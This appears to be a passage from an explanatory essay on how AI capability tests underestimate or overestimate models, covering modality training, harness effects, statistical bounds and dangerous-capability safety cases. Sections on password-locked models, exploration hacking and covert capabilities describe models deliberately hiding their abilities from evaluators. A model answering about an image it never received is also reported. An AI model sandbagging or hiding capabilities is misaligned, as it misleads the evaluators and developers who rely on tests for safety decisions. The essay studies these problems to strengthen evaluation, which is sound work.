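Han and colleagues then tried a training method that they call blind visual instruction tuning. Before the usual fine-tuning on questions about pictures, they added a phase with the same kind of questions and answers but no pictures. It improved both of the larger models:

| Type of question | Language mixture | With blind phase | Reasoning mixture | With blind phase |
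|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 46.9% | 48.2% | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| Knowledge | 28.4% | 30.3% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Charts and printed words | 21.5% | 20.8% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Vision-centric | 46.3% | 47.0% | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| Overall | 37.3% | 38.2% | 38.6% | 39.6% |

The blind phase can't have taught the models to see, but it may have taught them how to phrase their answers, so that the later phase could be used for learning from the pictures. It may also have taught them to answer from the wording of the question and what they already knew. The scores suggest that this second effect explains at least part of the result. They rose most on knowledge questions, which a model can often answer from memory, and fell on questions about charts and printed words, where guessing rarely works.

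The overall gain of 0.9 points is about two thirds of the gain the researchers got by changing the text in a trillion-token training run. Picture tests, like audio tests, therefore need to be checked against a run without the signal.

Han and colleagues advise against making the method standard because a model should detect when a picture is missing, and many do not. The researchers asked various chatbots what was visible in an image they had not attached. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that there was no image, but Claude Opus 4.1 described an urban street with buildings and trees.

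### Abilities hidden by narrow training

Training on a new modality can also make a model look less able than it is. The clearest early example is *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). *SALMONN* joined two audio encoders to Vicuna, a text-based model with 13 billion parameters, and trained a connector and LoRA corrections on about 4,400 hours of audio. The training tasks included transcribing speech, describing sounds and recognising emotions.

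The resulting model did well on these tasks but could do little else. When the researchers played it a recording and asked for a story, it never wrote one. It tended to perform a familiar task instead, such as briefly describing the sound. It followed the instruction 29% of the time when it had to answer a spoken question, and 4% when it had to combine a spoken question with evidence from background sounds.

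When Tang and colleagues reduced the strength of the LoRA corrections, the α in the formula above, from 4.0 to about 2.0, the missing abilities appeared without further training. An evaluator who tested the model only at 4.0 might have concluded that it had never learned them. The weaker corrections also made the model considerably worse at the tasks it had been trained on.

They then kept both by having the weakened model write stories about twelve audio clips, restoring the corrections to full strength, and training the model on one story at a time for twelve steps.

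| Task | Before the stories | After the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a request for a story | 0% | 100% |
| Answers a spoken question correctly | 19% | 41% |
| Combines speech and background sound correctly | 2% | 50% |
| Errors in transcribing clear speech | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Twelve stories are far too few to teach a model to understand speech and background noise, especially when the model wrote them itself. The ability must have come from Vicuna's text training and the earlier audio training, and the narrow tasks had masked it. Recovering it depended on the details of the training, since it barely returned after twelve steps on stories with the audio left out or after training on long transcripts.

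The recovered scores still understate what the combined model's components could do. When Tang and colleagues transcribed the spoken questions with Whisper and gave the text to Vicuna, Vicuna answered 77% correctly, compared with 41% for the combined model.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

SALMONN is an easy case because the training was so brief. Models usually improve gradually over thousands of examples, which makes it harder to tell whether a model is learning a new skill or learning to use one it already has. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can get identical scores before training. To distinguish the two, they propose measuring how much usable information the model has to absorb from the examples.

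The measure starts from the model's loss on each example, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If it gives the right answer a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit. Excess description length, or EDL, adds up how much worse the model did on each new example than the finished model does on average:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model has trained on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples.

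Suppose two models learn to tell hippos from elephants. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit, and both finish at 0.1. The first has losses of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 on its first three examples and stays at 0.1 after that, so its EDL, the total loss above the final level, is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with a loss that averages 0.45 above the final level, so its EDL is about 450 bits. The two models have the same losses before and after training, but the first needed to learn almost nothing from the examples.

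Donoway and colleagues develop the measure mainly through proofs and simplified examples, but there is some evidence that real models behave this way. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close as much as half of the performance gap it studied.

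A learning curve may be steep at first only because the model is learning the format, such as replying "hippo" instead of writing a paragraph about hippos. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models need to use the same method.

When a language model is joined to an encoder, a learning curve can show that the training examples supplied little of the combined system's ability, but not whether the rest came from the encoder or the language model. If the encoder already separates hippos from elephants, the system will learn their names from very few examples, however little the language model knew about either animal. To find out which component supplied the ability, researchers also have to swap the encoder or the language model, as Merullo and colleagues and Han and colleagues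 did.

### What a fine-tuning result measures

A fine-tuning score, such as the one Verma and Pilanci got from GPT-2, measures what a model can learn to do with a given amount of data and computation, not what it can do now. An evaluator therefore has to report, along with the score, how many examples the model trained on, how many weights could change, how much computation the training took, and which encoder supplied the input. A model that reaches 77% after twelve examples is very different from one that reaches it after 50,000.

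The score is only a lower bound on what somebody with the same resources could achieve, because others may use those resources better. Rothermel and colleagues, for example, scored 9.5 points higher than Lu and colleagues with the same model and the same photographs.

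## How to estimate what a capability test has missed

One good drawing proves that a model can draw a bicycle, if the drawing wasn't copied or lucky, but an evaluator could prove that the model can't only by ruling out every prompt, tool, budget and training run that anybody might try.

Anyone with the same model can repeat a set-up that worked, but a failure is evidence only about the conditions the evaluator tried. For those conditions, the evaluator can calculate how strong that evidence is.

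### No successes in 60 tries

Suppose a text-only model tries 60 times to write a program that sounds like a barking dog, and fails every time. If each try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

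So the model's true success rate could be as high as about 4.9%. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

A rate of 4.9% is large enough to matter. If every try had that chance, someone who made 50 tries and could recognise a good bark would get at least one about 92% of the time. A single success in 60 tries puts the rate at 0.085% or more, with 95% confidence. That lower bound is tiny, but the success shows that the model can do the task at least occasionally.

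The 4.9% limit also depends on the 60 tries being independent. Suppose they were 20 repeats of each of three prompts, and each prompt either always works or never does. The evaluator then has only three independent trials, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. If the 60 tries were independent but the judge recognises only half of the successful barks, the limit doubles from 4.9% to about 9.7%.

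If the model instead tried 60 different sounds once each, the limit applies to its average over sounds of that kind. An average of 4.9% could mean a small chance on every sound, or near-certain success on one sound in twenty and none on the rest. Trying again would help only if the chance is spread over all the sounds, so each sound is worth trying several times.

The limit applies only to the prompt and channel tested, however many times the test is repeated. The model might do far better with a sound library that supplies ready-made noises and filters, and 6,000 failures without the library would be no evidence either way.

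### One model at 70% and at 100%

An untried set-up can change a score by much more than the statistical uncertainty. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. Models receive each screen as text, so this is another visual task that they handle through an indirect channel. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are good evidence about set-ups, but not about a modality missing from training, because the first two models can read images and the third presumably can too.

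ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up.

The two runs used different harnesses, the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize uses a minimal standard harness for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories, which is called compaction.

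ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller breakdown for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter harness and no reasoning effort, well above where its standard results seemed to be leveling off. In the standard runs, the last two increases in effort added 4.5 and 3.4 points, so an evaluator who had only those results might reasonably think that Astra was approaching a limit somewhere in the sixties or low seventies. A bigger budget doesn't explain the difference, because every adapter run cost less than the cheapest standard run.

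Another oddity in the standard results is that Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. An evaluator who tested only those two settings could have concluded that reasoning made Astra perform worse.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what went wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this finding.

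The choice of harness can change which model looks better. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's main table, which doesn't name the harness, Fable scored 97.72% but trailed Astra. Faisal also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

ARC Prize reports both kinds of score because the standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for finding out what a model can do.

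ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that modelled moving patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Whether that counts as the model's ability depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and it is best to decide before seeing the score.

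### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Normally nobody knows how much a test has missed, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers can estimate the gap by hiding a known ability in a model and checking how much of it various methods recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 with password-locked models. They fine-tuned each model to perform normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password then serves as the answer key. If a model scores 60% with the password and 10% without it, and some method raises the second figure to 55%, the method has recovered 45 of the 50 hidden points, or 90%. (Those figures are invented.)

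The main methods differ in what the evaluator has to supply. Prompting needs only better instructions or a few worked examples. Fine-tuning on demonstrations needs correct answers for the model to copy. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning recovered most of the capability that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on demonstrations. According to Jang and colleagues, the methods that fine-tune the model generally did better. That is a good reason not to stop at prompting when a test produces a low score.

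Reinforcement learning can reinforce only successes that the model happens to produce. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 60 will contain no successes about 94% of the time, leaving nothing to reinforce. Training on demonstrations avoids this problem, but someone has to be able to write them. A model may also underperform during elicitation training, so a flat training curve doesn't prove that an ability is absent.

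Neither experiment tested an unfamiliar modality, so the results may not carry over. A password-locked model already has the whole ability in a format it has practised, so training mostly has to remove a restriction. A text-only model that has never tried to synthesise a bark may know something about barking and about audio code without having connected the two. Training would have to build that connection, which could take many more examples. If so, the results from locked models would make elicitation in an unfamiliar modality look easier than it is.

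Abilities could also be easier to elicit in a new modality than in these experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do badly without the password, so a better prompt had to overcome that training. Nobody has trained a typical model to draw badly, and telling it that its picture is wrong may be enough to get a better one, as it was for GPT-3.5. Experiments with hidden abilities are therefore useful for ranking elicitation methods, but their recovery rates shouldn't be used to correct a score on a new modality.

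### Questions that need no picture or sound

Tests can also overestimate a model by crediting it with an ability that its answers didn't require. Foo and colleagues' audio-trained models scored 24 points lower on MMAU without the recordings, but that drop understates how much the sound contributed, because the recordings couldn't improve answers that were already right without them.

A better measure divides the gain by the room for improvement:

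(score with signal − score without) / (1 − score without)

The models scored 44.6% on MMAU without the recordings, so the recordings let them correctly answer 0.240 / 0.554, or about 43%, of the questions they would otherwise have got wrong. For GPT-J with its best image encoder, the same calculation gives only about 5%. The measure is rough because it assumes the signal never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

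An evaluator could also remove the questions that a model can answer blind, meaning without the picture. Asking each question once isn't enough, because a model that guesses on a four-option test will get about a quarter of them right. If the evaluator asks each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, a pure guesser would get all five right on only about one question in 1,024. The evaluator needs to insist on an answer, because a model that declines to guess without a picture will get an artificially low blind score.

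Pairing some questions with the wrong recording or picture also helps. If the model relies on the signal, its score should drop; otherwise it should stay about the same. For a text-only model, the same checks apply to whatever carries the signal, such as a list of coordinates.

### A procedure for estimating what is missing

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend that evaluators define the capability and agree on a threshold before testing, so that nobody argues about the pass mark after seeing the results. They also want test items kept out of training data. Their advice comes from experience with cybersecurity tests, and they acknowledge that it would benefit from experimental validation. Combined with the experiments on drawing, sound and hidden abilities, it suggests the following procedure:

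| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Define the ability without reference to a format, and set a pass mark | Gekker and colleagues for the definition and pass mark; leaving out the format is an inference |
| List the channels through which the model could show it | Inference from the differences between drawing tools |
| Test each channel on easy items | Nedungadi and colleagues |
| Repeat the test without the signal | Foo and colleagues; Merullo and colleagues |
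| Use new items | Gekker and colleagues; Willison |
| Raise effort until scores level off, then change the set-up | ARC Prize's results; the order is an inference |
| Fine-tune, with controls | Hofstätter and colleagues for fine-tuning; Rothermel and colleagues for controls |
| Report the channels not tested | Inference |

Reading a floor plan is a harmless ability to try this on. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a text-only model can do it, and defines it as working out how to walk from one room to another, given where the walls and doors are. The pass mark is 80% on four-option questions about eight-room flats. The evaluator will report results with and without code separately.

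One possible channel is a list of coordinates. The kitchen might be the rectangle from (0, 0) to (4, 3) and the hall the rectangle from (4, 0) to (6, 8), with a door from (4, 1) to (4, 2). The door connects the two rooms because it lies on the wall they share, which runs from (4, 0) to (4, 3). Other channels include SVG, a plan drawn with typed characters, and ordinary sentences. Sentences are risky because one like "the kitchen opens onto the hall" gives away the answer.

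The evaluator starts with easy questions, such as which room has a corner at (6, 8). The model gets 98% of these right when the plan is given as coordinates, but only 61% of similarly easy questions right when the plan is drawn with typed characters. A low score in the typed format would therefore be very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. The figures here and in the next table are invented.

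| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Published plans with coordinates | 52% |
| Published plans, coordinates removed | 43% |
| New plans with coordinates, rooms labelled A to H | 36% |
| New plans, coordinates removed | 25% |
| New plans, short reasoning | 55% |
| New plans, long reasoning | 63% |
| New plans, reasoning four times as long | 64% |
| New plans, long reasoning and code | 88% |
| New plans, no reasoning, after fine-tuning on 50 other plans | 58% |
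| The same, but with the answers in the 50 plans shuffled | 37% |

The model first scores 52%, but it still scores 43% when the evaluator removes the coordinates, probably because it knows that bathrooms tend to be near bedrooms and that front doors open into halls. The evaluator therefore writes a program that generates 300 new plans with random layouts and meaningless room names. On these plans, the model scores 25% without coordinates, the same as guessing, and 36% with them. The 36% is lower than the original score but much better evidence that the model can read a plan.

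More reasoning raises the score to 63%, but then quadrupling its length adds only one point. That point could easily be chance, since the margin of error with 300 questions is about five points either way. An evaluator who stopped here would report a plateau well below the pass mark. But when the model can run code, it writes a short program to find which rooms share a door, and scores 88%.

Fine-tuning helps explain the low score without reasoning. Training on 50 example plans raises it from 36% to 58%. The same training with shuffled answers leaves it at 37%, so the gain didn't come from learning how to format a reply. Whether the plans drew out an existing ability or taught a new one is harder to tell. The evaluator could fine-tune a weaker text-only model on them, and if that model barely improves, the plans probably aren't enough to teach the task from scratch. The evaluator could also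 record how quickly each model learns, since Donoway and colleagues' measure is designed to separate these cases.

The evaluator also asks for complete routes through 60 two-floor flats with a staircase, and the model gets none right. The zero-success calculation gives an upper limit of 4.9% on the model's success rate for that prompt, with coordinates and no code, on similar flats.

The final report would give 88% with code and 64% without it as levels the model reached in these tests. It would list the zero result with its conditions and state that the evaluator did not properly test SVG or plans made of typed characters, did not try code on the two-floor flats, and fine-tuned on only 50 examples. If somebody later got 75% without code by using SVG, that result would be consistent with the report, which had already listed the gap.

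How much of this work an evaluator should have to do is a policy question, especially when the ability is dangerous. The procedure may miss the best set-up, because evaluators can list only the channels they think of.

### Inner and outer limits

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proposes a mathematical way to obtain an upper bound on a model's ability. The evaluator starts with fixed lists of situations and possible answers. A strategy gives the probability of each answer in each situation, and the model's ability is the set of strategies it can carry out within a given budget. The aim is to enclose this set between an inner and an outer limit.

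The inner limit consists of strategies that the evaluator has already got the model to use, together with mixtures of them. The outer limit comes from a series of specially designed scoring tasks. If the model's best possible score on one of them is 68%, the evaluator can rule out every strategy that would score more. After enough tasks, the remaining strategies form a region that must contain everything the model can do. (Liu calls these tasks probes, but they have no connection with the probes that read a model's internal activity.)

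When the inner and outer limits nearly meet, the evaluator can predict the best result the model could get on other tasks, including ones it has never attempted, provided they use the same situations, answers and budget. Ordinary test scores don't come with this guarantee.

The hard part is finding the model's best possible score. Suppose a model makes errors 40% of the time on one scoring task. The evaluator allows 3 points for chance and 5 for imperfect elicitation, and concludes that the model's error rate can't go below 32%. Liu's proof holds only if the 5-point allowance is correct, but that allowance is a limit on the elicitation gap, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out. Someone who tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness would have needed to allow about 30 points, and couldn't have known this from the standard scores.

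The evaluator could instead treat the harness as part of the declared set-up. The bound would then hold despite Astra's higher score, but only for the standard harness. Liu's result is therefore best understood as a way to extend knowledge about elicitation from some tasks to others, and that knowledge has to come from another source.

The number of scoring tasks is another obstacle. With n situations and a possible answers, Liu shows that it is enough to use at most

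(1 + 8R/δ)^(n(a − 1)), where R = √(n(1 − 1/a))

Here δ is the largest acceptable distance between the model's true set of strategies and the outer limit. For ten situations, two answers and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 3.5 × 10²² tasks. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula gives a number that always works, not the smallest one. But Liu also proves a minimum for methods that must work for every possible set of strategies. For a given list of situations, that minimum rises steeply as the evaluator demands more precision.

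Open-ended use is harder still. Liu considers a case with two possible answers, where the evaluator must reconstruct the model's behaviour from a limited number of exact measurements. In the worst case, the error is half the share of use that falls outside the situations measured. If 100 common situations make up 90% of what people ask, measuring those leaves a worst-case error of 0.05. If requests vary continuously, so that no exact situation recurs, the worst-case error stays at 0.5 however many measurements the evaluator makes.

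That is too pessimistic for most real models, since it allows a model's behaviour in one situation to be unrelated to its behaviour in a nearly identical one. A model that can route people through 300 random flats will probably manage the next one. But this prediction assumes that similar tasks get similar results, and an evaluator who relies on that assumption should state it.

Unknown channels can make these theorems irrelevant without refuting them. Suppose an evaluator bounds a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions about floor plans. The bound holds even if the model could draw a perfect plan in SVG, because drawing was never among the listed answers. A new tool or encoder changes the strategies available to the model, so Liu treats evidence and tools separately from extra computation. In this framework, if a score exceeds the most that extra computation could achieve, after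 allowing for changes in the tasks, the model must have gained new information or a new way to act.

The distinction isn't always easy to apply. Liu notes that retrieval may either help a model search evidence it already had or give it something new. The older ARC-AGI-3 harness has the same ambiguity. Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning let the model reuse its earlier conclusions, which looks like better use of existing information, but keeping the oldest moves, which the harness used to discard, restored information the model had lost.

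Liu's firmest upper bound doesn't depend on elicitation. If two situations reach a model as identical input, it must give each possible response with the same probability in both, however long it reasons. Suppose two flats have identical coordinates, but a tall wardrobe fits in only one of them because the ceilings differ. If the file leaves out ceiling heights and the model has no other source for them, its accuracy on whether the wardrobe fits will average at most 50% across the two flats. Adding the ceiling heights to the file can raise that limit, but no prompt or fine-tuning can.

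## What this means for dangerous-capability testing

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could give substantial help with serious harm, such as an attack on a power grid. If an evaluator misses that ability, the developer could release the model without the safeguards it needs, whereas failing to notice that a model can read floor plans probably hurts nobody.

Developers use low scores on dangerous-capability tests as evidence of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how Google DeepMind makes this argument. The developer works out how somebody could use a model to cause severe harm and how capable the model would have to be. It then chooses a score on a set of tasks to represent that level of capability. If the model scores lower, the developer concludes that the misuse is implausible and that the model needs no safeguards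 against it. The paper calls a structured argument of this kind a safety case, and this one is based on the model's inability to help cause the harm.

A claim that a model cannot do something sets an upper bound on its capability. If the model fails a test, the result supports that claim only for the set-ups the evaluator tried, and an attacker can try others.

An evaluator can't safely assume that every model can do everything, because high scores also have consequences. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra after internal tests found significant progress in cybersecurity and agentic coding, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict test leads developers to restrict useful models needlessly, and that people may no longer trust the test when a real danger appears.

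### Safety arguments that rest on limited ability

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (acting on aims their developer didn't intend). The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are roughly the abilities needed to do harm without getting caught. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

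METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

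If the models were much more capable than the tests had shown, the reviewers would lose their main reason for calling the risk low. That reason also gets weaker with each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.

Meanwhile, evidence that the models are limited has become harder to get. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic then based its judgement of their capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but couldn't. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate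 leading research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

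The June test used software tasks, a format in which evaluators have years of practice and many hard problems. If they can't find an upper bound there, they will struggle even more with sound or robot control, where they have fewer tasks and a failure is more likely to come from the channel.

### How hard an evaluator should try

An attacker may put much more effort into misusing a model than the developer's own testers do. Shah and colleagues therefore call it naive to argue that if the testers can't cause simulated harm with the model, nobody outside the company can cause real harm with it. They want elicitation comparable to what a motivated attacker would do, but acknowledge that the right amount is unsettled.

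Some safeguard tests compensate for their limits by giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. An evaluator could do something similar for an unfamiliar modality by giving the model a tool or an encoder that attackers don't have yet.

Shah and colleagues also assume that general capabilities won't jump while the inputs to AI development, such as computation and research effort, grow gradually. That assumption lets a developer forecast when a model will reach a threshold and prepare safeguards in time. A new channel may make the forecast wrong even if the assumption is true. For example, a forecast of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results based on the standard harness would have been wrong after a change of harness alone.

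In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues regard safety tests as giving only a lower bound on potential risk, because nobody can always elicit a model's full ability. They also want developers to report tests both with and without safeguards. A model that refuses a request can look like one that can't fulfil it, and the two call for different decisions. They found that Meta had described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" even though the models still refused some requests.

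Refusals can be particularly misleading in an untrained modality. Because its training included such replies, a chatbot may reply that it can't draw or hear, even though it could write an SVG image or answer questions about a sound from a list of its frequencies. An evaluator who counted that reply as a failure would be measuring the model's description of itself rather than its ability.

A missed ability is hardest to correct when a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back. Bowen and colleagues think open release is probably safe if a model shows no dangerous capabilities before safeguards are added and refuses dangerous requests afterward. But outsiders control how a released model is used. They can fine-tune it or attach an encoder, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with existing code-writing models.

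The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers some of this. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's second draft, which Bowen and colleagues quote, required developers to compare each model's risk with and without safeguards. The final version, from July 2025, calls for state-of-the-art evaluations in the modalities relevant to a risk, and for elicitation that matches what potential misusers could realistically achieve.

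Those requirements are sensible, but somebody has to decide which modalities are relevant. A developer could rule out audio because its model never trained on it. Evaluators would be less likely to miss an indirect channel if they based the list of relevant modalities on what the model can read and write, including code.

### Written questions read aloud

When a model gains a new modality, the easiest way to test it is to convert existing questions into that modality. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, which it had trained on text, images and audio together. According to the GPT-4o system card, an August 2024 report on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI used a text-to-speech program to turn written test questions into recordings. It played these to GPT-4o and in most cases scored only the words of the reply.

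Converting written requests to synthetic speech is a reasonable way to check whether a model that refuses a request in writing also refuses it when spoken. The method works less well for equations and code, which are awkward to read aloud, and a synthetic voice lacks the background noise of a real call.

The larger problem is that a transcript looks the same whoever is speaking. On rare occasions during testing, GPT-4o replied in a voice that resembled the user's without being asked to. A test that scored only the words could not have found this, because voice imitation has no equivalent in writing. OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices and adding a classifier to detect any others.

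An evaluator needs text tests converted to the new format for harms that a model could already cause in text, and new tests for harms that the new format makes possible. GPT-4o was trained on audio, so voice imitation was fairly easy to anticipate. New harms are harder to anticipate when the model uses an indirect channel.

### Biology in pictures and letters

In biology, text overlaps with other modalities. Biologists write DNA in an alphabet of four letters and proteins in one of about twenty, so a text-only model may have read many sequences without ever training on what its developer would call biological data. LAB-Bench, a public set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions from 2024, includes questions about sequences and about figures from research papers. A text-only model can attempt the sequence questions directly, but it needs a person or another program to describe the figures.

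The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions, combining text and images, about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% of them right. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. o3 takes images as input, so its score is not evidence about performance in a modality a model was never trained on. The test also measures advice about laboratory problems, not the ability to do the work by hand.

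An evaluator could learn more from a result like this by running the questions twice more, once without the pictures and once with written descriptions in their place. If o3 did as well without the pictures, they would be irrelevant to its score. If it did as well with descriptions, a text-only model connected to a captioning program might do nearly as well, as Qwen3 did with descriptions of recordings. In that case, leaving images out of a model's training would provide little protection.

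The sequence questions need the opposite check. A low score might mean that the model doesn't understand the biology, or that its tokenizer splits long strings of letters badly. A model that can run code avoids the tokenizer problem by having a program count or compare the letters, so a score without code is a poor upper bound on what the model can do.

### Language models at the controls of a robot

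In July 2025, *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* stated that language models lacked an embodied understanding of the physical world. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and advertised its skill at 3D modelling, which made people wonder whether it could also control robots (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The week after that skill drew attention, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm, and after five attempts it painted a very good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

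Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained Astra on robot data. If it didn't, Astra must have worked out the painting movements from images, code and descriptions. Either way, someone who had looked only at Astra's coding scores would have had little warning that it could paint.

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote (Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. A full success scored 100, and partial progress earned partial credit.

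The firm had also tested models on real robot arms, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives those scores:

| Model | Robot arm score | Humanoid score | Humanoid episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 | 71.0 | 61 of 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 78 | 53.7 | 41 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75 | 57.5 | 43 of 100 |

Astra and Sol scored almost the same on the arm, but Astra scored 17 points higher on the humanoid. An evaluator who had tested both models on the arm but only Sol on the humanoid would have badly underestimated Astra's humanoid score. It isn't publicly known whether any of these models were trained on robot data.

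Astra's average also obscures large differences between tasks. Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart or walking to a goal, and these four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Astra's ten failures at laundry are weak evidence that it can't do the task, though. If the episodes were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

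Partial credit also matters. Astra's 39 failed episodes earned about 26 points on average, and a robot that does only part of a job may be all the help a person nearby needs to finish it. The designers of a dangerous-capability test therefore have to specify who else is involved before they can define success.

Every model completed the walking task every time, but this may not have taken much skill. Robots often come with pretrained software, called a controller, that keeps them upright and moves their legs while the language model decides where to go. In an earlier study, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or had simple tools for orientation. The team concluded that the models of the time couldn't control humanoids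 without a pretrained controller. When a robot uses one, its score therefore measures the combined performance of the model and the controller.

The channel made an even larger difference in a test by the data company Toloka. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had GPT-6 Astra operate a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler test when it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, but 90% of the time on the harder test when it controlled the movements from what the cameras showed. An evaluation that used only the menu would have greatly underestimated Astra's ability, even though a menu of safe, simple commands seems like a natural way to begin.

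Results for one model also go out of date quickly. The robotics company XDOF has tested models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. Its records included 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt, all of which failed. Pooling them would put the success rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then unfolded the T-shirt. Its average success rate across the 16 tasks was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The 2.1% limit remained valid for the models that had failed but did not predict what the next model could do.

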